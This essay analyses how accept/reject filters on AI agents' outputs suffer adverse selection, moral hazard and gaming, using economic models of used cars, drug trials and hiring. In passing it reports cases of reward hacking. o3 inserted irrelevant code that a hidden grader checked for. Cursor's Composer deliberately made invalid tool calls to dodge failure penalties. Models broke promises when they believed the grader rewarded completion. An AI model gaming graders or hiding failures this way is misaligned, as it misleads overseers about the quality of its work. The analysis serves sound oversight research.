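# Adverse selection when accept/reject filters screen the outputs of AI agents

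## Accept/reject filters, hidden quality and adverse selection

AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, with little supervision. The people who receive the work often cannot tell whether it is good, and checking all of it thoroughly could take as long as doing it by hand. They therefore use a filter, which is a rule or reviewer that accepts or rejects each output based on imperfect evidence of its quality. The overseer sets the filter and is harmed by the bad outputs that get through. The agent here means the AI system together with whoever runs it, and it benefits each time an output is accepted.

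A filter sorts the outputs that reach it, but it can also change which outputs reach it, because agents and the people who run them respond to screening. Insurers and lenders encountered this effect long before AI agents existed. Economists call it adverse selection when the response makes the pool worse.

In software projects, automated tests can act as a filter on patches (proposed changes to the code) written by AI agents. If a patch passes, a maintainer, someone responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed, even after the study allowed for their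 inconsistency. Some patches did not fix the fault, some broke other code, and some were just badly written. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest of the five models dates from 2025, so the figure is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

Two numbers describe a filter. The true-accept rate is the probability that it accepts a good output, and the false-accept rate is the probability that it accepts a bad one. A third number, accepted quality, measures what the overseer ends up with. It is the share of accepted outputs that are good, which machine-learning researchers call precision. The "half" in the patch study is a measure of accepted quality, though it is easy to mistake for a false-accept rate. Converting one to the other requires knowing what share of the original pool was good.

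### From error rates to accepted quality

Suppose agents submit 100 patches, half of them good, to a filter that accepts 90% of good patches and 20% of bad ones. The filter accepts 45 good patches and 10 bad ones, so 82% of accepted patches are good, compared with 50% without the filter.

In general, write *g* for the good share of the pool, *t* for the true-accept rate and *f* for the false-accept rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

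accepted quality = *gt* / (*gt* + (1 − *g*)*f*)

The denominator is the share of all outputs that the filter accepts, 55% in the example. It is an average of *t* and *f*, weighted by the numbers of good and bad outputs, so it lies below *t* whenever *t* is larger than *f*. Accepted quality is *g* multiplied by *t* and divided by that smaller number, and so it comes out above *g*. Any filter that accepts good outputs more often than bad ones therefore raises quality, however weak it is, provided that the pool stays fixed and each output gets one attempt. (Retries break the second condition, by giving bad work several chances to slip through.)

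The filter does harm if the pool deteriorates so far that accepted quality drops below 50%, which the overseer could have had by accepting everything from the old pool. The filter multiplies the odds of good to bad by *t*/*f*, which is 4.5 in the example, so accepted quality falls to 50% when the odds in the new pool are 1 to 4.5, a good share of about 18%. Above that share, the filter still beats accepting everything from the old pool, though by less than the overseer may believe. If the good share slips from 50% to 40%, accepted quality is 75%. At 30% it is about 66%, and an overseer who measured the filter on the old pool and still expects 82% is 16 points too high.

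The share of good patches in the pool can fall to 18% because good patches leave or because bad ones are added. If all 50 bad patches stay, about 39 of the 50 good ones have to leave, and the filter then accepts roughly 10 good patches and 10 bad. If all the good ones stay, the number of bad ones has to rise from 50 to 225, and the filter accepts 45 of each. Half of the accepted patches are good in both cases, but only in the first has the overseer lost most of the good work. AI agents can often produce extra attempts easily, so a large increase in bad work seems at least as plausible as a large loss of good work.

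### Akerlof's used cars

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic account of how a pool gets worse, using the example of used cars. Someone who has owned a car for a while knows fairly well whether it is a lemon (a defective car). Buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The cars for sale are then worse on average than the cars on the road, so buyers offer less, and owners of middling cars drop out too.

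In the paper's worked example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car of quality *x* at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so selling any car could benefit both. But at a price *p*, only the owners of cars worth less than *p* to them will sell. The average car on offer then has quality *p*/2, which buyers value at three quarters of the price, so they refuse to buy. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

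Akerlof adds that if owners knew no more than buyers about each individual car, trade would go ahead. Hidden quality therefore causes adverse selection only when one side has private information. In the case of AI agents, the agent must know something about its output's quality that the overseer does not. The better-informed side cannot simply announce what it knows. As *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out, the owner of a sound car would like to reveal its condition, but the buyer cannot take the owner's word for it.

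Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, list three sources of private information for AI agents: an agent has read material that its supervisor has not, the supervisor cannot predict the agent's behavior from the model's internal parameters, and the agent's reasoning may be partly or wholly hidden. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives a hypothetical but realistic example. A coding agent proposes to restructure a company's login system and, on inspecting the code, finds a hidden timing bug that the change will expose. The chief executive who must approve the proposal is not a programmer and will learn of the bug only from failed logins and complaints.

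Some researchers have applied the used-car argument to AI products. In the simulated labor market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), employers cannot observe an agent's ability. The paper predicts that new agents will suffer most, because few people have used them and benchmark scores are a poor guide to performance in real work. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports a user study in which people choose among AI systems of hidden quality, and some of the lemons match the good systems on measured accuracy. The participants act as buyers, so the study tells us much more about how hidden quality affects adoption than about whether good sellers leave the market.

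In the used-car market, good and bad cars fetch the same price, but a good output is more likely than a bad one to pass a filter. Adverse selection therefore requires something else to draw the good outputs away. The usual explanation is the outside option, which is what an agent gets by not submitting, for example by taking its output to someone else. Suppose acceptance is worth $10. With the filter in the example, submitting a good patch is worth $9 on average and submitting a bad one $2. In the simplest case of adverse selection, another client can recognize good patches and pays $9.50 for them, so agents take the good ones there and submit only the bad ones to the overseer's filter.

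Selection can also favor good submissions. If there is no other client and each submission costs $3, a good patch is still worth submitting but a bad one loses a dollar on average, so the pool improves before the filter rejects anything. This is advantageous selection, in which better types are more likely to take part. Einav and Finkelstein (2011), in *Selection in Insurance Markets*, trace the idea to 1990 work by David Hemenway, who called it "propitious" selection. In insurance, it can arise when cautious people are both keener to buy cover and less likely to need it. Models of participation show how a filter's error rates, the submission cost and the outside options determine which kind of selection occurs.

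### Moral hazard, gaming and filter error

A pool can get worse because worse agents have joined it, or because the same agents are taking less care, which economists call moral hazard. Einav and Finkelstein explain that in insurance, adverse selection means that people who know they are at high risk choose to buy, while moral hazard means that people who were alike before buying behave differently afterwards. Both leave the insurer with more claims from the people it covers, and both would leave an overseer with more bad submissions. But the remedies differ. Rauba and colleagues recommend monitoring or payment by results when the problem is hidden action (moral hazard), and stronger screening when it is a hidden type (adverse selection).

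*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses a text game to test for moral hazard in AI. An agent can collect a small reward, or give it up and pay a fee to uncover a danger that threatens another agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid for the check in 98.9% of cases when the fee was 0.15 and in 4.4% when it was 0.40. Anthropic's Fable 5 followed its own payoff less closely. In a stripped-down version of the game, it paid for the check in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so left it worse off, although it had worked out the payoffs correctly. The people who run agents face the same temptation to put their own payoff first. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models an agent that privately chooses which language model to use and how much computation to spend on a job. If a filter pays the same for everything it accepts, an operator may well pick the cheaper model and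 tolerate a few more rejections.

Gaming is different because the agent does spend effort, but on passing the filter rather than on improving its output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The model inserted text-handling code that had nothing to do with the task, because a hidden grading file checked for it.

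Filters also make errors that don't depend on anyone responding to the filter. The patch study mostly shows this kind of error. METR took the patches from existing benchmark runs, so no agent decided whether to submit, yet the tests passed many patches that maintainers would refuse. The maintainers also erred, or at least disagreed with their colleagues, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the projects had merged. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that tests written to validate one particular change may reject other valid solutions to the same problem.

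The formula helps distinguish these problems. Adverse selection and moral hazard both lower *g*, the good share of what arrives. Gaming by agents with bad outputs raises *f*, the false-accept rate. If gaming raised *f* in the example from 20% to 60%, accepted quality would fall from 82% to 60% with the pool unchanged. Even without gaming, filter error keeps *t* below 100% and *f* above zero.

### What makes an output "strategic"

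People call an agent's output strategic in situations that have little in common. The most familiar is when an operator chooses what to submit, for example by having an agent write ten patches, looking them over and sending in three. This shifts the quality of the pool only if the operator has private information about the patches' quality. If the operator cannot tell good patches from bad and picks three at random, the share of good patches stays the same on average. The information can be indirect, as when an operator who could not judge a patch alone learns about its quality from the offer of a client who has inspected it.

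An output can also be strategic because training rewarded acceptance. The Tab feature in the code editor Cursor suggests the programmer's next edit, and its developers train the underlying model on which suggestions users accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns an average of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion when *p* is above 25% and otherwise taking its outside option of showing nothing. The reward in actual use is more complicated. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, but these figures don't measure whether the accepted code was better.

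Rewards of this kind can go wrong when the model has an unintended way to score zero. When Cursor trained its coding agent, Composer, it at first threw out any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. According to Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer*, the model learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Until then, Composer was in effect choosing which of its work was graded, and the graded work would have looked better than its work as a whole.

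Training of this sort requires private information to produce selective silence, because the model must pick up some sign of which outputs will fail. General drift toward whatever passes requires none, since a model can come to write code in the style that reviewers like without any representation of the reviewers or information about whether a particular patch is bad.

In the strongest sense, the model itself reasons about the filter. This is hard to detect from behavior, because a model that seeks the grader's approval and a model that seeks to do good work act alike whenever the grader rewards good work. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, and another copy on documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. Then they gave both copies a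 coding job that could be finished only by breaking a promise. With a version of o3 from late in a training run that included no safety training, the copy that believed the grader rewards finishing the task broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. For a version from earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it was trained on any documents, so the large effect came from believing that the grader rewards honesty.

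A model that reasons about reviewers needs a belief about the filter. It needs private information about its own output only if it uses that belief to decide what to submit or to conceal a defect it has found. Experiments are needed to determine whether current models know enough about their own work to do this. When review becomes stricter, an operator who hears of the change can adjust what to submit the same day, and so can a model that reasons about reviewers, once it learns of the new rule. A model that training has only shaped toward acceptance will keep producing the same kind of output until someone retrains it.

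## Theory: who submits when the filter is announced in advance

An operator who knows how strict a filter is can work out whether an output is worth submitting. Economists and statisticians have mostly modeled this decision for drug trials and job applications, where a company or job-seeker knows something about its own quality and must spend money or time before anyone evaluates it. The same calculation applies to AI agents, though the money and time involved are very different.

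### The participation rule

Let *R* be the reward for acceptance, *p* the chance of passing, *c* the submission cost and *o* the outside option. An agent submits if

*Rp* − *c* > *o*

For a good agent (one with a good output), *p* is the true-accept rate *t*, and for a bad agent it is the false-accept rate *f*. The agent's net gain from submitting is *Rp* − *c* − *o*. If this gain rises with quality, bad agents drop out first when conditions get harder, so any selection is advantageous. If it falls with quality, good agents drop out first and selection is adverse.

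When everyone pays the same submission cost, the cost cancels out of the comparison. Good agents then gain more from submitting than bad ones if

*R*(*t* − *f*) > good agents' outside option − bad agents' outside option

In other words, the filter has to favor good work by more than the agents' alternatives do. This condition depends on the difference *t* − *f*, while accepted quality in a fixed pool depends on the ratio *t*/*f*. A stricter filter can raise the ratio but shrink the difference, so a filter that is better at telling good work from bad can end up accepting worse work.

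### A stricter filter that accepts only bad work

Suppose acceptance is worth 10 and submitting costs 0.5. Good agents can earn 7 elsewhere and bad agents can earn nothing. The overseer replaces the 90%/20% filter from the patch example with a stricter one that accepts 70% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. The ratio *t*/*f* rises from 4.5 to 7, so in a fixed pool that is half good, the share of accepted outputs that are good would rise from 82% to about 88%.

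But the pool changes with the filter. Under the first filter, a good agent expects 9 from submitting, minus the cost of 0.5 and the 7 it could earn elsewhere, for a net gain of 1.5. A bad agent expects 2 minus 0.5, also 1.5, so both submit. Under the stricter filter, the good agent's net gain is 7 − 0.5 − 7 = −0.5, so it leaves. The bad agent still gains 0.5 and submits, so everything the stricter filter accepts is bad. The table also shows what happens if good agents can earn only 5 elsewhere.

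| Good / bad outputs accepted | Good agents' outside option | Good agent's net gain | Bad agent's net gain | Accepted quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 20% | 7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 70% / 10% | 7 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 90% / 20% | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 70% / 10% | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 88% |

With an outside option of 5, the stricter filter works as intended. With an option of 7, the overseer could still make it work by paying more. At a reward of 11, a good agent expects 7.7 from the stricter filter and gains 0.2 by submitting, so the good agents return and accepted quality is 88%.

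The reversal also depends on good agents losing their outside option when they submit. *Does teacher testing raise teacher quality?* (Angrist and Guryan, 2007) models applicants for teaching jobs who can return to another career if they fail a test. Such an applicant risks only the submission cost, and applies if *p*(*R* − *o*) > *c*. If the good agent in the example could also keep its outside option after a rejection, it would submit under the stricter filter, because 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 exceeds the cost of 0.5. It would stay out only if its outside option exceeded about 9.3.

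An operator can often offer a rejected piece of software to someone else, which makes the reversal less likely. The reversal is more plausible when the output is useful to only one client, or when the operator has limited capacity and must choose in advance which client to work for.

### Making bad submissions unprofitable

Drug approval is a simpler case, because a company that stays out of the approval process earns nothing from its drug. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a company knows whether its drug works and must pay $10 million for a clinical trial. The trial leads to approval for 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, an ineffective drug brings in $5 million on average and costs $10 million to test. Companies with ineffective drugs therefore don't run the trial, and every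 approved drug works.

If approval is worth $1 billion, testing an ineffective drug makes an average profit of $40 million. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective. Cutting the false-accept rate to 0.5% means that testing an ineffective drug loses money on average again. In general, bad agents with no outside option don't submit when *Rf* < *c*, meaning the false-accept rate is below the submission cost divided by the reward.

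Bates and colleagues prove that a regulator who knows nothing about the mix of effective and ineffective drugs must make the ineffective ones unprofitable to get the best worst-case result. If they are profitable, there could always be enough of them to leave the regulator worse off than if it approved nothing. This worry seems sensible for anyone screening AI outputs, since operators can produce bad ones in bulk.

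Under this rule, a looser filter is sometimes better. If approval is worth only five times the cost of the trial, the false-accept rate can reach 20% before testing an ineffective drug becomes profitable, so a 5% limit rejects effective drugs for no benefit. In one of the paper's examples, where trial results follow a bell curve, raising the limit from 5% to 20% increases the share of effective drugs that are approved from about 26% to 56%.

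Bates and colleagues also apply the rule to simplified versions of the standards used by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), assuming that trials cost $50 million in total. A placebo has a 0.0625% chance of succeeding in two separate trials. If approval is worth $10 billion, a company that submits a placebo loses $44 million on average. If only one of the two trials has to succeed, the chance rises to 4.94% and the company makes an average profit of $444 million. That standard is looser than the FDA's usual practice, although the agency approved aducanumab after one trial with a significant result and one without. The calculation shows when it would be profitable to submit a drug known to be ineffective, but it doesn't show that companies do so.

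AI agents can face a much lower ratio of cost to reward. If an accepted patch earns $10 and submitting it costs five cents, the false-accept rate has to be below 0.5% to keep bad patches out. Few filters are likely to be that accurate, so the overseer would probably also need to raise the cost of submitting.

### Good products that never apply

*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) lets drug quality vary by degrees and lets companies choose how many patients to enroll, at a cost per patient. The regulator announces a p-value threshold in advance and approves a drug if its p-value falls below that threshold. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as good as the company's if the drug were no better than existing treatments, so a lower threshold is a stricter test.

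If a drug of a given quality is worth submitting, every better drug is too, so companies apply only when their drug's quality is above a participation threshold. A stricter test raises this threshold. A company right at the threshold only breaks even, even with the best choice of trial size. A stricter test lowers its chance of passing at every trial size, so it would now lose money by applying and drops out.

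At the p-value that Hossain and colleagues call critical, the participation threshold equals the quality of existing treatments. Companies then submit every drug that is better than existing treatments and none that is worse. A stricter test can't reduce the number of bad approvals, which is already zero, but it discourages companies from submitting drugs that are only slightly better. The regulator should therefore never set the p-value below the critical one, however much more it fears bad approvals than missed good drugs.

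The regulator does not see the drugs that companies hold back, which can make a strict test look better than it is. Hossain and colleagues describe a case in which many drugs are slightly better than existing treatments. When the regulator loosens the test, companies submit these drugs, and many fail. The regulator then rejects a larger share of the good drugs submitted, even though a larger share of all good drugs reaches patients. An overseer who studied only submitted outputs could easily conclude that the looser filter was a mistake.

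The paper compares real standards with the critical p-value, using public figures on cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines. The median fixed cost of bringing a drug to approval was about $650 million for cancer and $141 million for heart disease, and each trial participant cost between about $50,000 and $136,000. At around the median revenue in each category, the critical p-value is close to the conventional standard of 0.05. For a cancer drug that would earn about $5 billion, it is between 0.1 and 0.2, so the conventional standard may be deterring some effective drugs with modest sales.

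The match with 0.05 is suggestive, but the inputs are rough. Revenue for cancer drugs ranges from $1.5 billion to $50 billion, and the data don't include drugs that companies decided not to test.

In both Bates's and Hossain's models, a company that stays out earns nothing, so applying always becomes more attractive as drug quality rises. A strict test can still deter applications for good drugs, starting with the weakest of them. The best drugs can drop out first only if their companies also have better outside options.

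### Submission costs and application fees

The overseer can discourage bad submissions by placing a burden, such as a fee or a delay, on every submission. If the burden is the same for all agents, it does not change which agents gain more from submitting, so it helps only if good agents already gain more.

Under the 90%/20% filter with a reward of 10, a bad agent expects 2 and drops out once the cost exceeds 2. If good agents have an outside option of 5, they have 9 − 5 = 4 to gain before the cost. Any cost between 2 and 4 therefore deters only bad agents, and every accepted output is good. If the outside option is 7, good agents have 2 to gain and also drop out once the cost exceeds 2, so no cost deters only bad agents. If the outside option is 8, a cost between 1 and 2 deters only good agents.

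Angrist and Guryan expect a similar effect in teaching. If the salary is fixed and the test is perfect, the able people with the best outside offers are closest to choosing another career, so having to take the test discourages them first. By 1999, 41 US states required prospective teachers to pass a test. Using national surveys from 1987 to 2000, Angrist and Guryan found that the requirement was associated with higher teacher pay, but found no evidence that new teachers were better qualified. Lost applicants may have offset the benefits of screening, or the tests may have measured little of value. One of the study's main measures of quality, the selectivity of a teacher's college, is also only a rough guide to teaching ability.

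Their model draws on a theory of how testing sorts workers, from *Wages as sorting mechanisms in competitive markets with asymmetric information* (Guasch and Weiss, 1980). A later version, *An Equilibrium Analysis of Wage—Productivity Gaps* (Guasch and Weiss, 1982), lets each firm choose a hiring standard, a wage schedule and an application fee. If productivity within each ability group follows a bell curve, workers who pass the test earn more than the value of what they produce, while those who fail earn less than that value after the fee. Applying therefore appeals most to people who expect to pass.

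A submission fee can make even a weak filter useful. Suppose a filter accepts 55% of good outputs and 45% of bad ones, the reward is 10 and nobody has an outside option. With a fee of 5, good agents make an average profit of 0.5 and bad agents make an average loss of 0.5, so only good agents submit. But good agents would also stay away if they had an outside option worth more than 0.5.

Charging only for rejected outputs works better, because bad agents pay more often. In the earlier example with the 90%/20% filter and the outside option of 7, no ordinary fee could separate the two groups, but a charge of 5 for each rejection, with no other cost, does. A good agent pays 0.5 on average and still gains 1.5 by submitting, while a bad agent pays 4 on average and loses 2. Cursor's penalty for rejected code suggestions gives its model a similar incentive.

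A cost deters an agent from submitting only if the agent can still avoid it. A drug company decides whether to pay for a trial after learning something about the drug from early research, but an operator often learns about a patch's quality only after paying for the computation that produced it. Submitting the patch may then cost almost nothing. High computing costs could reduce the number of patches that operators produce, but they would not stop an operator from submitting a bad patch that already exists.

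### Why an employer may prefer a noisier interview

More accurate screening can also discourage applicants. *Recruitment and Selection in Organizations* (Alonso, 2014) models a firm that posts a wage and interviews job-seekers, each of whom has a rough idea of how well they would suit the firm. Applying takes time and effort. The firm hires anyone whose expected productivity, given their interview score and their decision to apply, exceeds the wage.

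A more precise interview leads the firm to demand a higher score. It also makes scores follow suitability more closely, so strong candidates expect higher scores and weak candidates lower ones. The effect on applications depends on the marginal applicant, for whom applying is only just worthwhile. A weak marginal applicant expects a lower score but needs a higher one, and so stops applying. A very strong one expects a higher score, but the required score rises by more, so they also stop applying. Between these extremes, the increase in the expected score can exceed the increase in the required score, and the more precise interview then attracts more applicants.

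When a more precise interview deters applicants, the firm may prefer a less precise one, even if the more precise one is free. The firm would profit from hiring the marginal applicant, so it loses money when that person stays away, and it can win them back only by raising the wage for everyone. Each improvement in the interview also prevents fewer mistakes than the last. Alonso shows that if the applicant pool is very selective or hardly selective, profit falls once precision passes a certain level. If the firm has a fixed number of vacancies, a more precise interview always deters some applicants.

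This problem differs from adverse selection. In Alonso's model, all job-seekers have the same outside wage, so the people who stop applying are the least suited to the firm, and the average quality of applicants rises. The firm suffers because fewer people apply. Alonso notes that a wage cut, which can only improve the pool in this model, may not improve it if better-suited people also have better offers elsewhere. For an overseer with more AI-written patches than anyone can review, losing the marginal ones probably does little harm, and the case for a noisier filter is weak.

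### Agents that are unsure of their quality

Bad agents can stay out only if they know, or at least suspect, that their outputs are bad. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, assume that an agent knows only the probability that its product is bad. Call this *b*. The agent's chance of passing is then (1 − *b*)*t* + *bf*. If it has no outside option, it submits as long as *R* times this chance is at least *c*, which means that

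*b* ≤ (*tR* − *c*) / ((*t* − *f*)*R*)

An agent at this limit passes with probability *c*/*R*, so the share of its accepted outputs that are bad is *bf* divided by *c*/*R*. Shi and colleagues prove that this is the worst case.

With the 90%/20% filter, a reward of 10 and a submission cost of 3, agents that know their outputs are bad don't submit. But an agent that is unsure submits whenever it puts the chance of a bad output below about 86%. If every agent were close to that threshold, about 57% of accepted outputs would be bad. A cost just above 2 would exclude every bad output if agents knew their quality exactly. When they are unsure, the overseer would have to raise the cost to about 5.3 to guarantee that no more than 20% of accepted outputs were bad.

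A small increase in the filter's false-accept rate can bring in a new group of agents. In one of the paper's simulations, a tenth of agents have a 30% chance of having a bad product, and the rest have an 80% chance. The lower-risk group starts applying when the false-accept rate reaches about 16%, and the higher-risk group joins at about 32%. When the second group joins, the share of approved products that are bad jumps from about 16% to nearly 60%. Experiments are needed to test whether AI models can predict the quality of their own work well enough to behave like either group.

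Shi and colleagues also consider risk-averse agents, who would turn down a gamble that only breaks even on average. Risk aversion makes doubtful agents less willing to submit. Assuming that an effective drug earns $25 billion, the paper estimates that among drugs approved on the basis of a single trial with a p-value below 0.01, at most about 39% are ineffective if companies care only about average profit, and at most 23% if they are highly risk-averse.

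Good agents dislike risk too, so a regulator that underestimates how much they dislike it may set a standard so strict that nobody applies. But for an operator that submits thousands of patches, good and bad luck average out, so it will probably behave much more like the risk-neutral agents in the simpler models.

### Filters that agents do not know or trust

Agents decide whether to submit based on what they believe about the filter. Suppose the overseer in the worked example switches to the 70%/10% filter without telling anyone. Good agents keep submitting at first, and accepted quality rises to 88%. Once they notice that the filter is rejecting three in ten of their outputs instead of one in ten, they stop submitting and accepted quality falls to zero. An operator with thousands of submissions would notice quickly, while one with a handful might take months. A short trial of a stricter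 filter could look like a success because the good agents have not left yet.

Agents must also believe that the overseer will stick to the filter. If a submission cost keeps out every bad agent, everything that arrives is good, and a busy overseer may stop checking. Bad outputs then become worth submitting again. In the example with a cost of 3, a bad agent that would have lost 1 under the filter makes 7 if the overseer accepts everything. If the cost is a fee that the overseer keeps, the temptation is instead to reject good work for profit.

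Shi and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the regulator cannot change its threshold after publishing it. In Alonso's model, the employer cannot commit to a bar in advance. It sets the bar after seeing who has applied, and it sets a lower bar when the pool is more selective.

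## Theory: gaming the filter and offering a choice of filters

Most of the models so far let agents choose whether to submit but give them no way to disguise a bad output. In practice, an operator can often have an agent rework a bad patch until it looks right. How well a filter screens out bad outputs then depends on what the disguise costs and who pays for it.

### Signals that cost bad agents more

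*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how employers can learn about workers' ability from their education even if schooling does nothing for productivity. A signal such as education separates good types from bad only if it is harder for the bad types to get. If less able workers could get a degree as easily as able ones, they would get one too, and employers would learn nothing from it.

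Suppose an overseer pays 10 for an accepted patch and requires a written explanation with it. Each page costs a good agent 1 and a bad agent 2, because a patch that doesn't work is harder to write about convincingly. A bad agent will write up to five pages, so a six-page requirement keeps bad patches out, and good agents still gain 4. If a page cost both agents 1, no page requirement could deter bad agents without also deterring good ones.

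A nine-page requirement would also keep bad patches out, but good agents would gain only 1. In Spence's labor market, the requirement depends on what employers have come to expect of good workers, and Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) note that the model has many equilibria. Some are wasteful. Autor (2016), in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, points out that a market can produce too much information this way, because what a signal reveals may be worth less than the resources spent producing it. An overseer who announces the requirement in advance can at least choose the least burdensome requirement that works.

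### What cheap polishing does

Written explanations stop working as a signal once a language model can produce a convincing one with almost no effort. To see how a filter can fail, suppose that half of all outputs are good and always pass. A bad output passes only if the agent polishes it, and the effort this takes ranges evenly from 0 to 50 across bad agents, in the same units as the reward. If the reward is 10, polishing is worthwhile for the fifth of bad agents whose effort is below 10. Out of 100 outputs, the filter accepts 50 good ones and 10 bad ones, so 83% of accepted outputs are good.

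If polishing costs fall by three quarters, they range from 0 to 12.5, and four fifths of the bad agents polish. The filter then accepts 50 good outputs and 40 bad ones, so 56% of accepted outputs are good. Once the highest cost drops below 10, every bad output passes and the filter is useless. The true-accept rate stays at 100%, so an overseer who checked only whether good work was getting through would not notice that the filter was accepting more bad work.

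Raising the reward lowers accepted quality just as cutting the cost of polishing does. With a reward of 40 and the original costs, four fifths of bad agents polish. A higher reward can draw back good agents who had better options elsewhere, but here it also makes polishing profitable for more bad agents. A submission fee has the opposite effect. With the lower costs and a fee of 7.5, only the fifth of bad agents who can polish for less than 2.5 make a profit, so accepted quality returns to 83%. But good agents now gain only 2.5, and they leave if they can earn more elsewhere.

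Easy imitation can also discourage people from becoming skilled. Pal and Park (2026), in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, model job applicants who either study their field deeply or study it superficially and use AI to write papers. Recruiters see how many papers an applicant has and whether they pass an interview. Applicants who studied deeply always pass, and some of the others fail. Suppose the job is worth 10 to an applicant and the extra effort of deep study subtracts 4. Even if the applicant would have many papers either way, deep study is worthwhile only if at least 40% of superficial applicants fail the interview.

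When papers alone don't justify hiring someone, several outcomes can be stable. In one, nobody studies deeply, so recruiters learn nothing from whether an applicant passes the interview, and they hire nobody. In another, recruiters hire only applicants who pass with *few* papers, because everyone with many papers has relied on AI.

### Why a gameable score should get less weight

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study agents with two hidden traits: their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and their gaming ability, which is how easily they can do better than that. If all agents gamed equally, an observer could correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every score. But when gaming ability varies, a high score may come from a good agent that hardly games or a mediocre one that games a lot. As the stakes rise, scores reveal more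 about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

They also find that showing agents' actions to more observers can leave the existing observers less informed. A coding test that one client uses privately could therefore become less informative when many clients rely on it, because a high score is then worth more to operators.

What an overseer should do about this is the subject of Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. They consider decisions that rise steadily with a score, such as a website's position in search results. Let *n* be the agent's natural score, *a* its gaming ability, *w* the weight that the overseer gives the score, and *m* how easy the score is to manipulate. The agent then produces

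score = *n* + *mwa*

so gaming increases in proportion to the weight. In the paper's main example, *m* is 1, and natural scores and gaming ability vary by the same amount and are uncorrelated. An overseer who studied the scores before anyone had a reason to game them would choose a weight of 1. If the overseer then kept updating the weight to fit new data, it would settle at about 0.68, which is the best response to the gaming that it causes. The best weight is lower still, at about 0.59.

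The average squared error in this example is (1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴ if the overseer corrects for the average amount of gaming. The first term is the error from underweighting real differences, and the second is the error from gaming. A weight of 1 gives an error of 1, the same as ignoring the score. Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces the error from 0.317 to 0.289, or by about 9%.

At a weight of 0.68, the overseer is already making the best use of the scores it receives, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm and has the immediate benefit of reducing gaming. But at 0.59 the scores are more informative, and an overseer who took them as given would want to raise the weight to 0.74. Agents who expected that would game more, so the lower weight works only if the overseer can commit to it.

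One way to commit to giving gameable evidence less weight is to keep the raw evidence from the decision-maker. In *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019), an intermediary combines several features, which agents can game, into a single score. The decision-maker does better with the score than with all the features because it can't give the gameable ones more weight after the fact. Competition makes commitment harder. Frankel and Kartik note that a bank that underused credit data would be at a disadvantage to other banks. Similarly, when many clients use the same public benchmark, each has little influence on how much operators game it, and so has little reason to give it less weight.

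An accept/reject filter can't respond to a score gradually, but it can reject some good-looking outputs at random. In the polishing example with the lower costs, suppose the overseer accepts only half of the outputs that pass. Polishing is then worth 5 on average, so 40% of bad agents do it instead of 80%. Out of 100 outputs, the overseer accepts 25 good ones and 10 bad ones, and accepted quality rises from 56% to 71%. However, the overseer also throws away half of the good work and, as before, is tempted to accept every output that passes, because 71% of them are now good.

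*Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) shows that making a score harder to game can increase gaming when the score determines a price, such as a wage or the terms of a loan. If most of the variation in scores comes from gaming, a partial improvement can increase the market's trust in the score by more than it reduces the scope for gaming. The improvement never increases gaming when the score ranks candidates for a fixed number of places, as when an overseer accepts the best twenty patches each week.

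### When gaming ability varies widely

Frankel and Kartik's advice to reduce the weight leaves open whether a more elaborate filter could do better. Qian and Yu (2026) answer this in *Screening AI-equipped applicants* for an employer who hires a fixed share of its applicants. The employer sees each applicant's credentials and work history, which Qian and Yu summarize as observable quality. Applicants also have a latent quality that the employer can't see, and they submit reports about it, such as cover letters and take-home assignments. Exaggerating in a report takes effort, but less for applicants with greater gaming ability. The employer announces the chance of being hired for every combination of observable quality and report, and applicants then choose their reports.

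Qian and Yu assume that, among applicants with the same observable quality, the ability to game the filter is independent of latent quality. Their example is surgeons with similar qualifications, whose skill at polishing a resume with AI need not reflect their skill at surgery.

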